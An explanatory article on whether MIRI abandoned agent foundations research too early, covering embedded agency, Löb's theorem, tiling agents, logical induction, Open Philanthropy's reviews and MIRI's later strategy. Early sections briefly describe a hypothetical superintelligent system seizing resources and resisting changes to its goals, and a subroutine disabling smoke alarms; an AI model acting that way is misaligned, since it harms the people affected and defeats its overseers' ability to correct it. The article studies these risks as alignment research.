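# The dispute over whether MIRI gave up on agent foundations research too early

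## What agent foundations research is, and what a verdict on it could mean

Agent foundations is theoretical, mostly mathematical research into what agents, beliefs, goals and trust between minds are. Its researchers want answers before anyone builds superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led the research from 2013. In June 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, and researchers have since argued about whether it gave up too early.

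The research is meant to help with AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why they expect this to be hard. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have reasons to take resources that people are using, and to resist anyone who tried to change its goals. Understanding what its makers meant would not by itself stop it, just as knowing that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction does not stop people from using contraceptives.

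Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). In 2013 it cut back on public outreach and moved its research toward mathematics (MIRI, 2013). Its staff distinguished "philosophy problems", which nobody yet knows how to state crisply, from "math problems", which a mathematician can start on without sharing MIRI's fears. They hoped to turn every philosophy problem into a math problem, as Claude Shannon had done for information. Mathematical work could also attract outside experts. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of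 one result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had read it and commented.

The dispute turns on a handful of dates.

- 2013: MIRI makes mathematical research its main work. A written agenda follows in December 2014.
- 2017: MIRI shifts its main effort to a new program, engineering-heavy and mostly unpublished, and keeps agent foundations going beside it.
- December 2020: in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, writes that the 2017 program has "largely failed".
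- January 2024: Bourgon announces that policy and communications will probably rank above research.
- June 2024: MIRI announces the parting with the agent foundations team.
- Mid-2026: Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, announces a successor team, with several former MIRI researchers, at an organization that works on automating alignment research.

### Why begin with theory

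Soares and Fallenstein thought testing would not be enough to establish that a machine is safe. They gave the example of two researchers who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator in 2002. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A superintelligent system would have far more ways to find solutions its designers had not anticipated.

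*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the worry a mathematical form. Suppose you need a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be catastrophic. You can't understand the code, so you can only watch the output. Among programs of length $L$, some print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0, and the longest such delay grows with $L$ faster than any computable function. No feasible period of watching rules those programs out. This is a worst case that assumes arbitrary programs and an observer who sees only their output. A real engineer may be better placed, but to inspect a system's goals, they would have to know what a goal looks like inside the system.

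That is the main argument for theory. A safety check has to establish claims like "this system will keep its goal when it rewrites itself", and nobody can check that claim without a definition of "goal", or of what makes the rewritten system the same agent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They argued that work on the first question could start at once, although the second has to wait until the system exists.

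They liked to compare the situation with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. The tree is far too big for anyone to run such a player, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, states the general rule that you are confused about a problem if you cannot write a program that would solve it given infinite computing power. In *MIRI’s Approach*, from 2015, Soares used a similar test to choose what to work on, looking for problems that would stay unsolved even with vast computing power and very simple goals.

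Soares (2018) called this kind of work deconfusion, which means making a vague question precise enough that people can think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One example is the question of what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of the equation "eight plus infinity equals infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 had no coherent answer, but a student today does because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts that others could learn.

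It isn't clear that the theory must come first. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that in many fields application came before theory, and that their own work might turn out irrelevant. An early reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone could develop a useful safety theory ahead of advanced AI, and thought safety and capability would have to evolve together. Soares's answer, in effect, is that capability will advance even without the theory. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, and humans pursue ice cream and video games at the expense of spreading their genes. AI developers might produce advanced AI the same way. This is a good reason to want the theory early, but it doesn't show that anyone can develop it early. The chess analogy helps less than it seems to, because Shannon already had a complete definition of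 checkmate and alignment researchers have nothing comparable.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

A robot that has to keep an office building warm as cheaply as possible needs a model of the building to plan well. If the robot's computer sits in the basement, a complete model of the building would include the computer's memory, which holds the model. The model would therefore have to contain a full copy of itself as well as the rest of the building. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The robot can also make its own predictions false by acting on them. For example, if it predicts that the west wing will be cold at noon, it turns up the heating there.

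Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. Standard theories of rational choice don't address this problem. The cleanest of them is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each one a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the program that describes it, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It is separate from its environment, as a player is from a video game, and no computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, divide the problem of embedded agency into four parts.

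- Decision theory is about what it means for the robot to choose the best action, when its choice is just one more event in the building and only one of the options will ever happen.
- Embedded world-models are about reasoning well with a model much smaller than the building, when the true state of the building is not among the possibilities the robot can represent.
- Robust delegation is about how the robot, or its owner, could build a more intelligent successor and have grounds to trust it with the original goal.
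- Subsystem alignment is about keeping the robot's own parts from working against the whole, as a routine for cutting the electricity bill might do by switching off the smoke alarms.

How much trouble hides in these can be seen from a problem that ought to be trivial. An agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants money. It knows its own program, which runs as follows: search for a proof that taking the \$5 yields more than taking the \$10; on finding one, take the \$5; otherwise take the \$10. Now consider the sentence $P$: "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets nothing." Suppose $P$ had a proof. The agent, given enough time, would find the proof and take the \$5. The first half of $P$ would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the \$10. So a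 proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent's logic can establish that much. A theorem of Martin Löb's finishes the job:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

where $\Box$ means "it is provable that". If you can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, you can prove $P$. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has no good definition for an agent that can know what it will do, and that people building powerful systems would be better off with a good definition. They say they are not predicting that real AI systems will fail in ways like losing the five dollars.

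### A narrow sense and a broad one

In the narrow sense, agent foundations means MIRI's 2014 agenda and what grew out of it. MIRI later added the phrase to the agenda's title to distinguish it from a second agenda, according to a 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The 2014 agenda centered on realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not had time to work out) and Vingean reflection (how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself). It also covered value learning and corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Demski and Garrabrant describe embedded agency as largely a refactoring of the same problems.

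In the broad sense, "agent foundations" covers any attempt at a basic theory of agency. Alex Altair, a researcher in the field, uses the term roughly this way in *Agent foundations* (2025), which describes an effort to understand agents, as a real phenomenon, by almost exclusively mathematical means. The broad sense includes the study of natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that many different minds would arrive at, and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks provable guarantees for idealized learning agents. Gillen counts part of Kosoy's work in the tradition that the 2026 team intends to continue.

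People in the dispute switch between the broad and narrow readings of "agent foundations", which causes the most confusion over MIRI's 2017 program. Soares described that program as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations. It also aimed at deconfusion, but through software and experiment. On the broad reading it probably counts as agent foundations, so MIRI's December 2020 announcement that it had "largely failed" sounds like a judgment on the whole field. On the narrow reading it does not count, and the same announcement named two pieces of theory, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and the infra-Bayesianism of Kosoy and Alex Appel, as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. Switching between readings can also make the field look better than it should. A good theorem about natural abstractions shows that foundational work is still producing results, but it is little evidence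 of whether MIRI's own team was close to producing any.

### Three verdicts

Someone who says that agent foundations didn't work out may mean that the results are wrong or useless. One commenter argued this at length in response to Altair's essay, which had said that experiments are beside the point because powerful agents do not exist yet. The commenter replied that humans and today's AI models do exist, and that a theory that can't explain anything about either gives us no reason to trust it about superintelligence. The commenter added that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. Another commenter cited Galileo's thought experiments and Turing machines in response, and said that most experiments are forgotten too. These examples settle little, because both sides chose them in hindsight. The verdict would prove premature if someone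 used the theory to predict how an actual AI system behaves, or if engineers came to rely on one of its definitions. The lack of such cases so far is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soares had warned in 2018 that progress would show mainly in abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. But this also means that outsiders have had little besides the researchers' word that there was progress.

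Sound results can also come too late. In 2024, MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, said they had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Their judgment depends on whether the research would take longer than the time left before superintelligence. It would turn out to be premature if superintelligence were further off than they thought, if governments halted its development, or if AI tools made the research much faster. New theorems alone would not refute it, and neither does the existence of a new team. Gillen, announcing that team, calls the work "unlikely to be very useful if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is developed soon".

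Finally, a funder can think the work worthwhile and still decide that somebody else should pay for it. In the LessWrong comments under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a MIRI staff member wrote that the leadership was not hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep supporting it, but considered its existence "net-positive". Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, then talked to the team and decided that it would be healthier in its own institution than in one "not hopeful about their work". Anyone who calls this decision premature would have to show that MIRI's money and attention achieved less elsewhere, or that the team lost years because it had no institution. There is some evidence for the second claim. AFFINE, which supporters set up to raise money for several of the former MIRI researchers, received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers kept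 applying for funds individually.

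## What the program produced and how outsiders judged it, 2013 to 2018

Two results give a good idea of MIRI's work on agent foundations. In 2013 MIRI researchers showed that a machine that acts only on mathematical proof can't easily trust a successor of the same kind. In 2016 a MIRI team found a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to prove. The second result helped persuade Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with serious doubts about MIRI's research, to more than double its yearly support.

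### Trusting a successor

An AI system that can improve itself may eventually replace itself with a better version, and the new version should keep the old one's goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modeled this with "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the basic model, agents act only on proofs. Real AI systems don't work like that, but proof is the strictest basis for trust and gives "trust" a precise meaning.

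The parent's proof system, $T$, contains the rules of arithmetic and whatever the parent knows about the world. The parent acts only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. The parent then considers building a faster child that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. It has to prove that building the child is safe. This looks harmless, since proofs in $T$ that are good enough for the parent to act on ought to be good enough for the child. The parent would try to prove it as follows.

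1. The parent reads the child's program and sees that the child takes an action $a$ only after finding a proof that $a$ is safe. With $\Box$ again meaning "it is provable in $T$ that", the parent knows that if the child takes $a$, then $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$.
2. To approve the child, the parent needs something slightly different: if the child takes $a$, then $\text{Safe}(a)$, whatever $a$ is.
3. The missing link is $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \to \text{Safe}(a)$. If $T$ proves the action safe, then it really is safe.

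In general, $T$ can't supply the link, even though it looks like a formality. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the problem for the agent with the \$5 bill, $T$ can prove $\Box P \to P$ only if it can prove $P$. So the parent gets the link for a particular action only if $T$ already proves that action safe. To find that out, the parent would have to think through each of the child's possible actions in advance, which leaves little reason to build a smarter child. A blanket guarantee for all actions would be worse, because $T$ would then prove even terrible actions safe, making its proofs worthless.

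The theorem has a short proof. Any system that includes arithmetic can form a sentence $L$ equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $P$", written $\Box L \to P$.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then it proves $\Box L \to P$, which is the same thing. It also proves $\Box L$, because $T$ can check its own proofs. The two together give $P$. So a proof of $L$ would lead to a proof of $P$, and $T$ can establish this much itself: $\Box L \to \Box P$.
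2. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. Chaining this to step 1 gives $\Box L \to P$.
3. But $\Box L \to P$ is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ has just proved $L$.
4. Since $T$ has proved $L$, it can prove $\Box L$, and step 2 then gives $P$.

There are ways around the obstacle, all a bit unsatisfying. The parent can use a stronger proof system than the child, one that proves the child's system sound. Each generation's system is then weaker than the last, and after a fixed number of generations an agent can no longer trust a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless chain of systems, each of which trusts the next, but the first system in their construction implies that standard set theory is inconsistent. Another method, parametric polymorphism, gives the agent a number $k$ that it knows nothing about. As long as $k$ is above zero, the agent may believe what its successor proves,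 with $k$ reduced by one. Someone outside the system can make $k$ as large as they like, so in practice agents can always keep trusting their successors. It's hard to say what $k$ would mean to the agent, though, and nobody offers this as a model of how a sensible mind should think.

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that an agent that reasons with probabilities may not face the obstacle at all, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. MIRI studied the proof-based version because it saw the failure as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and hoped that investigating the failure would lead to the gap. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that practical systems will run on rules of thumb, but argued that if the rules approximate something that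 wouldn't work, they probably won't work too well either. In 2018 Soares reported having stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and promised a paper, without giving a date.

### A market in mathematical claims

One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrated the problem behind MIRI's second big result by asking for the probability that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of $\pi$ is a 7. Nobody knows the digit, so a sensible answer is about 1/10. Classical probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of $\pi$, and the theory assumes a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. A reasoner with limited time therefore needs a different theory.

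Early in 2016 MIRI had two partial methods for assigning probabilities to logical claims. The first kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so that claims known to exclude each other never got probabilities adding up to more than 1. The second picked up statistical patterns, such as the fact that 3s and 5s seem to turn up equally often in $\pi$. According to Soares, the simple ways of doing these two things were incompatible. Later that year Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a single criterion covering both, which they named logical induction.

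Picture a stock market for mathematical claims. A share in a sentence $\varphi$ pays \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so its price on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, works as a probability. Meanwhile a theorem prover keeps adding sentences to a list, $D_n$, of what it has proved so far. The traders are computer programs, and only efficient ones count: the time a trader needs to work out its orders for day $n$ may grow no faster than some polynomial in $n$. If a trader buys $T_i(\varphi)$ shares of $\varphi$ on day $i$ (a negative number means a sale), its profit by day $n$ is

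$$V_n(W)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\varphi}T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi)\bigr)$$

where $W$ is a possible world, and $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true in that world and 0 if it isn't. Many sentences are still open on day $n$, so the definition looks at every world that doesn't contradict $D_n$. A trader *exploits* the market if there is a limit to how much it can ever be down, in any such world on any day, and no limit to how much it can be up. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

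Many results follow from this one condition, and the proofs usually describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false. Suppose the prices of $\varphi$ and "not $\varphi$" kept adding up to 90 cents. A trader could buy one share of each every day. Exactly one of them pays \$1 in every world, so the trader would make 10 cents a day forever with no risk. The condition rules this out, so the sum of the two prices must approach \$1.

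If the price of a claim that the theorem prover will never refute sank toward zero, a trader could buy one share when the price first fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend less than \$1 in total, but there would always be a possible world in which the claim is true and the growing pile of shares pays in full. So the price has to stop falling somewhere above zero.

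Prices can therefore become accurate long before proofs are found. Suppose a simple program prints an endless list of true claims, each much harder to prove than the one before. If new claims kept selling for less than 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the theorem prover to reach it, collect \$1 and buy another. The prices of new claims must therefore approach \$1 as they are listed, well before anyone proves them. For the digits of $\pi$, the price of "this digit is a 7" has to settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor, roughly speaking, comes to trust its own future prices. This is a probabilistic analogue of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs.

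"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm for setting prices, which shows that a market no efficient trader can exploit is possible. Each day the algorithm takes a growing number of traders from a list of all the efficient ones, gives each a budget to limit its losses, and combines them into one giant trader. It then searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing in any world. Such prices always exist, because the rules require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. The algorithm can, in effect, raise the price of whatever the giant trader is buying until it stops buying, or until the price reaches \$1 and buying can't bring a profit. The permitted gains shrink so quickly from day to day that their total never exceeds a fixed sum. If any single trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, so none can.

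The algorithm is too slow to run on anything interesting. It searches for prices by brute force, and with just 50 sentences and prices in whole cents there are already more than $10^{100}$ combinations to try. For each combination, it also has to consider every consistent way the sentences could turn out true or false. Faster hardware wouldn't fix the other weakness: the guarantees are about the long run and don't specify when they take effect, so they offer little assurance about a system that has to act by a deadline. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made this complaint about an earlier MIRI criterion, saying that a system could meet it and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computing time would eventually correct the mistake.

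Soares answered such complaints by pointing to what existed before. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction behind AIXI, can't be computed, and it still doesn't tell anyone how to reason about mathematical conjectures. Compared with that, an absurdly slow algorithm is progress. Two years later Soares described logical induction as an "interesting hint" about why people say "probably" in mathematics, rather than a full answer.

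MIRI's other main product of these years was functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017. The theory responds to two puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor has put \$1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing \$1,000. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. People who follow it nearly always leave with \$1,000. In the second puzzle, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence, so it recommends not smoking, and its followers give up a pleasure for nothing. Functional decision theory treats your choice as the output of a mathematical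 function, and recommends the output that would have the best results everywhere that function is at work. It recommends taking one box, because the predictor worked out your function to make its prediction. It permits smoking, because the gene doesn't depend on your function. But a function has only one output on a given input, and nobody has a good account of what would follow if it had another, which is much the same gap that cost the agent its \$10 bill. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who doubted most of MIRI's theory, thought its decision theory was probably a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly on the word of a few philosophers who had studied it. It had won few advocates among other philosophers.

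### The marks MIRI gave itself

Each year from 2015, Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area, and MIRI later scored the results. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) collected the scores, on a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"). Garrabrant made the predictions for 2018.

| Area | Scores for 2015, 2016, 2017 | Predictions for the same years | Prediction for 2018 |
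|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world one is part of | 5, 5, 2 | 3, 5, 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter agents) | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Error tolerance (including corrigibility) | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Value specification (giving a system the right goal) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 1 |

Eight of the fifteen predictions were exactly right and five were off by two points or more. By 2018 MIRI had merged the last three areas almost entirely into one, "robust delegation", and it warned that this made the record look better than it was. In 2016, for example, MIRI made progress on Vingean reflection rather than on error tolerance and value specification, where it had expected progress, but the merged area's score of 4 was only one point above the prediction.

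MIRI gave these scores to its own work, so the levels don't mean much to an outsider. The differences between areas are more informative, because MIRI had no obvious reason to favor one over another. The high scores went to the theory of reasoning, in the year of logical induction and the years leading up to it. Error tolerance and value specification, the two areas closest to what a developer would need to align a particular system, never scored above 2. Three years of work had not brought a theory of either noticeably closer, though MIRI could reply that the theory of reasoning has to come first, and perhaps it does.

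The pace also seems to have slowed after 2016, when the figure for logical uncertainty fell from 5 to 2. In its end-of-2018 fundraiser, MIRI (2018) called its latest published results in agent foundations "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers, including the tiling paper. MIRI's spending rose from \$2.1 million in 2017 to about \$3.5 million in 2018, so money was not the problem, but it was hiring for agent foundations much more slowly than for its 2017 program.

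### Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants

In September 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. In a statement explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy said it had considered giving \$1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of "strong reservations" about the research.

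To judge the quality of the research, Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for its five best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei read them, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed some of them. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it related to safety. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

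They concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research they might fund. A well-known summary of the advisers' view was that the five results together were about what one might expect from an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so this objection has held up better than the comparison to a graduate student.

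The reviews varied more than the summary suggests. The best were for a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built parametric polymorphism into HOL, a logic that mathematicians and engineers use to check proofs by computer. Their code lets one reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth, provided one assumes that certain very large sets exist. The external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection knew of no earlier system that could do this, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program.

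The two papers that led up to logical induction got much worse reviews. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of the second paper in "a day or two". Another found gaps in its proofs. A reviewer of the first paper couldn't see why anyone should care about the particular properties it established, and pointed out that its algorithm took doubly exponential time.

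Soares largely agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own, and said their value lay in the conflict between them, which had led to logical induction. Before the reviews, Soares had put the chance of a "good" external review at 20% for the first paper and 8% for the second. The HOL paper, which Soares had given only a 10% chance, was the one the reviewers liked best. Soares had also said that serious technical flaws would be a surprise, and afterwards a colleague had to post clarifications of a proof that Soares called "a bit lax". MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the bad reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. But a research program is hard to fund when its own members are its best judges, and Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to asking outsiders.

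A larger gap in the 2016 verdict was that only Christiano and Dewey reviewed logical induction, the fifth of the five results, because nobody had written it up yet and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. The comparison with a graduate student therefore came before most of the experts could study MIRI's best work.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give MIRI money despite its doubts. Hardly anyone was qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest of the four advisers, was the most optimistic about it. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when few others paid attention to it, and it brought new people into the field. Its staff had also put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any sum from nothing to \$1.5 million a year.

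A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, \$3.75 million over three years, which was about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the main reason was a single very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone like that who was so excited about MIRI's work. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It was still skeptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable. People who cite the grant as a vindication of agent foundations read too much into it, but it does show that the judgment of 2016 was less settled than the graduate student comparison suggests.

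### Whether the theory could reach a real AI system

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a personal assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of its agenda aimed at a complete description of good reasoning and decision-making from first principles. All five of the reviewed results belonged to this part. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the standard decision theories are unsatisfying, and that some design mistakes in an advanced system could be catastrophic. They disagreed about whether this kind of theory would help.

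Dewey gave the theory perhaps a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI, assuming it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. The figure was low partly because Dewey knew of no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an actual AI system. Engineers had found almost no use for AIXI, which is such a description. Another reason was that few AI researchers had taken up MIRI's work, though several prominent ones had taken up other problems MIRI had raised, such as corrigibility. Dewey lowered the estimate to 10% after allowing for other approaches, above all training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey thought such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgment, since even a vague one would be enough to tell that people don't want to be killed. Dewey still wanted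 work on the theory to continue at about its existing scale, because a 10% chance was worth pursuing and hardly anyone else would fund it.

Soares replied that AIXI is a poor test case because it mostly combines ideas that AI researchers already had. He thought Bayesian probability was a better one. Engineers rarely do exact Bayesian calculations, but they use the theory to understand why their methods work, and MIRI hoped logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. To illustrate the sort of mistake such a theory might prevent, Soares used the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed small but was still causing security holes more than 40 years later.

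Part of the difficulty was that people on both sides had different ideas of how the theory was supposed to help. Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted these ideas into four groups in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

The most modest claim for the research is that it is useful for something, without being the most important thing to do. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, argued that decision theory helps people see how an AI system that makes decisions in a flawed way could go wrong. The main objection is that better theory might speed up AI in general more than it improves safety, and Dai gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory. MIRI checked logical induction for this danger before publishing it. The objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the theory has no practical use, because if engineers can't use logical induction to make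 AI safer, they probably can't use it to make AI more powerful either.

MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion, the view that clearer concepts would help even if they never led to an exact theory. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a theory can support work built on it only if it is precise. He argued that an imprecise theory of rationality is several steps away from a working AI system, and that each step introduces errors. Richard Ngo added that researchers who study machine learning directly also clear up confusions. Soares answered that better concepts help with many kinds of failure at once, so one shouldn't expect a chain of steps from each result to each safeguard. Yudkowsky had made a related point before the 2016 reviews, and Soares published it with the comments on them. Yudkowsky said that the ideas that end up in a safe AI will be simple enough to explain in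 three paragraphs, and that the difficult mathematics is only there to help people find them. This may be true, but it makes progress very hard for outsiders to see until someone finds the simple idea.

A more ambitious hope was for a theory precise enough that someone could build an aligned agent from the ground up. Abram Demski expected this to be possible eventually. Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, which would mean that no such theory exists. Dewey worried that one might exist but require too much computing power to use. Somebody might also build superintelligence by other means first. Soares accepted that the first very capable systems would probably not rest on a principled understanding of their reasoning. But Soares thought that aligning them without one would be much harder than Open Philanthropy's advisers believed, and that basic research was more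 likely than they believed to change which kind of AI came first. Neither disagreement was about mathematics, so MIRI could not have settled them by proving a theorem. Soares thought these two disagreements explained most of the difference between the research that MIRI favored and the research that the advisers favored.

The last route is prediction, which means using the theory to work out roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for this, though some critics wrote as if MIRI had promised it. The objections to a precise theory are stronger here, because the theory has to cover whatever companies build, not just an agent whose builder chose a design to suit it. Prediction is also the only one of the four routes that would work on existing AI systems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher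 outside MIRI, defended it by comparing it to statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and pressure. Quantum mechanics in principle determines everything that statistical mechanics describes, but in practice nobody could predict much about a tank of gas from the quantum mechanics of its particles. Wentworth wanted a theory that would do for agents what statistical mechanics does for the gas.

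## The two verdicts of MIRI's leadership, in 2020 and 2024

In 2017, the year of Dewey's assessment, MIRI shifted its main effort from agent foundations to a new program. In December 2020 its leaders judged that this program had "largely failed". They kept the agent foundations team until June 2024 and gave a different reason for parting with it.

### The 2017 program

Most of what is publicly known about the program comes from a 2018 essay by Soares. The program had three themes and grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun work on its predecessor around 2015.

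The most ambitious was a new basis for optimization, which here means a computer's search for good solutions. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, in which a program measures how wrong a network's answers are, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The method works on almost any task, but nobody chooses the procedures the network learns, and they are hard to interpret afterwards. MIRI wanted a method that would be as broadly useful but easier to understand and to align. It didn't have to be fast or convenient, and Soares said it would not soon be used for tasks such as sorting pictures.

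MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition". A chess program that lists the moves it evaluated and their scores is transparent in roughly this sense, because a person can follow its reasoning. A person looking inside a neural network mostly sees numbers. Early AI researchers made their systems readable by writing the rules and symbols by hand, but MIRI didn't want to go back to that.

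The third theme was software experiments on alignment problems deeper than any previously tried in software. Soares gave few examples. One was whether there is a way, without loopholes, to put an upper limit on how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and a computer could check at once whether a piece of code was at least consistent. The research program was also easier to expand. MIRI had needed a rare kind of mathematician for agent foundations, but it thought good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. This mattered a lot because MIRI had more money than before and believed it was short of time. Soares reported that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

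### Secrecy and its costs

In the same essay, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit.

One reason was that ideas about alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares explained this worry with two examples from mathematics. A computer normally stores the square root of 2 as a single rounded number. With interval arithmetic, it stores one number slightly below the true value and one slightly above, so the user knows that the true value lies between them. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. But researchers relied on probability theory when they developed machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier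 without thinking much about it. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, so it preferred to wait before publishing.

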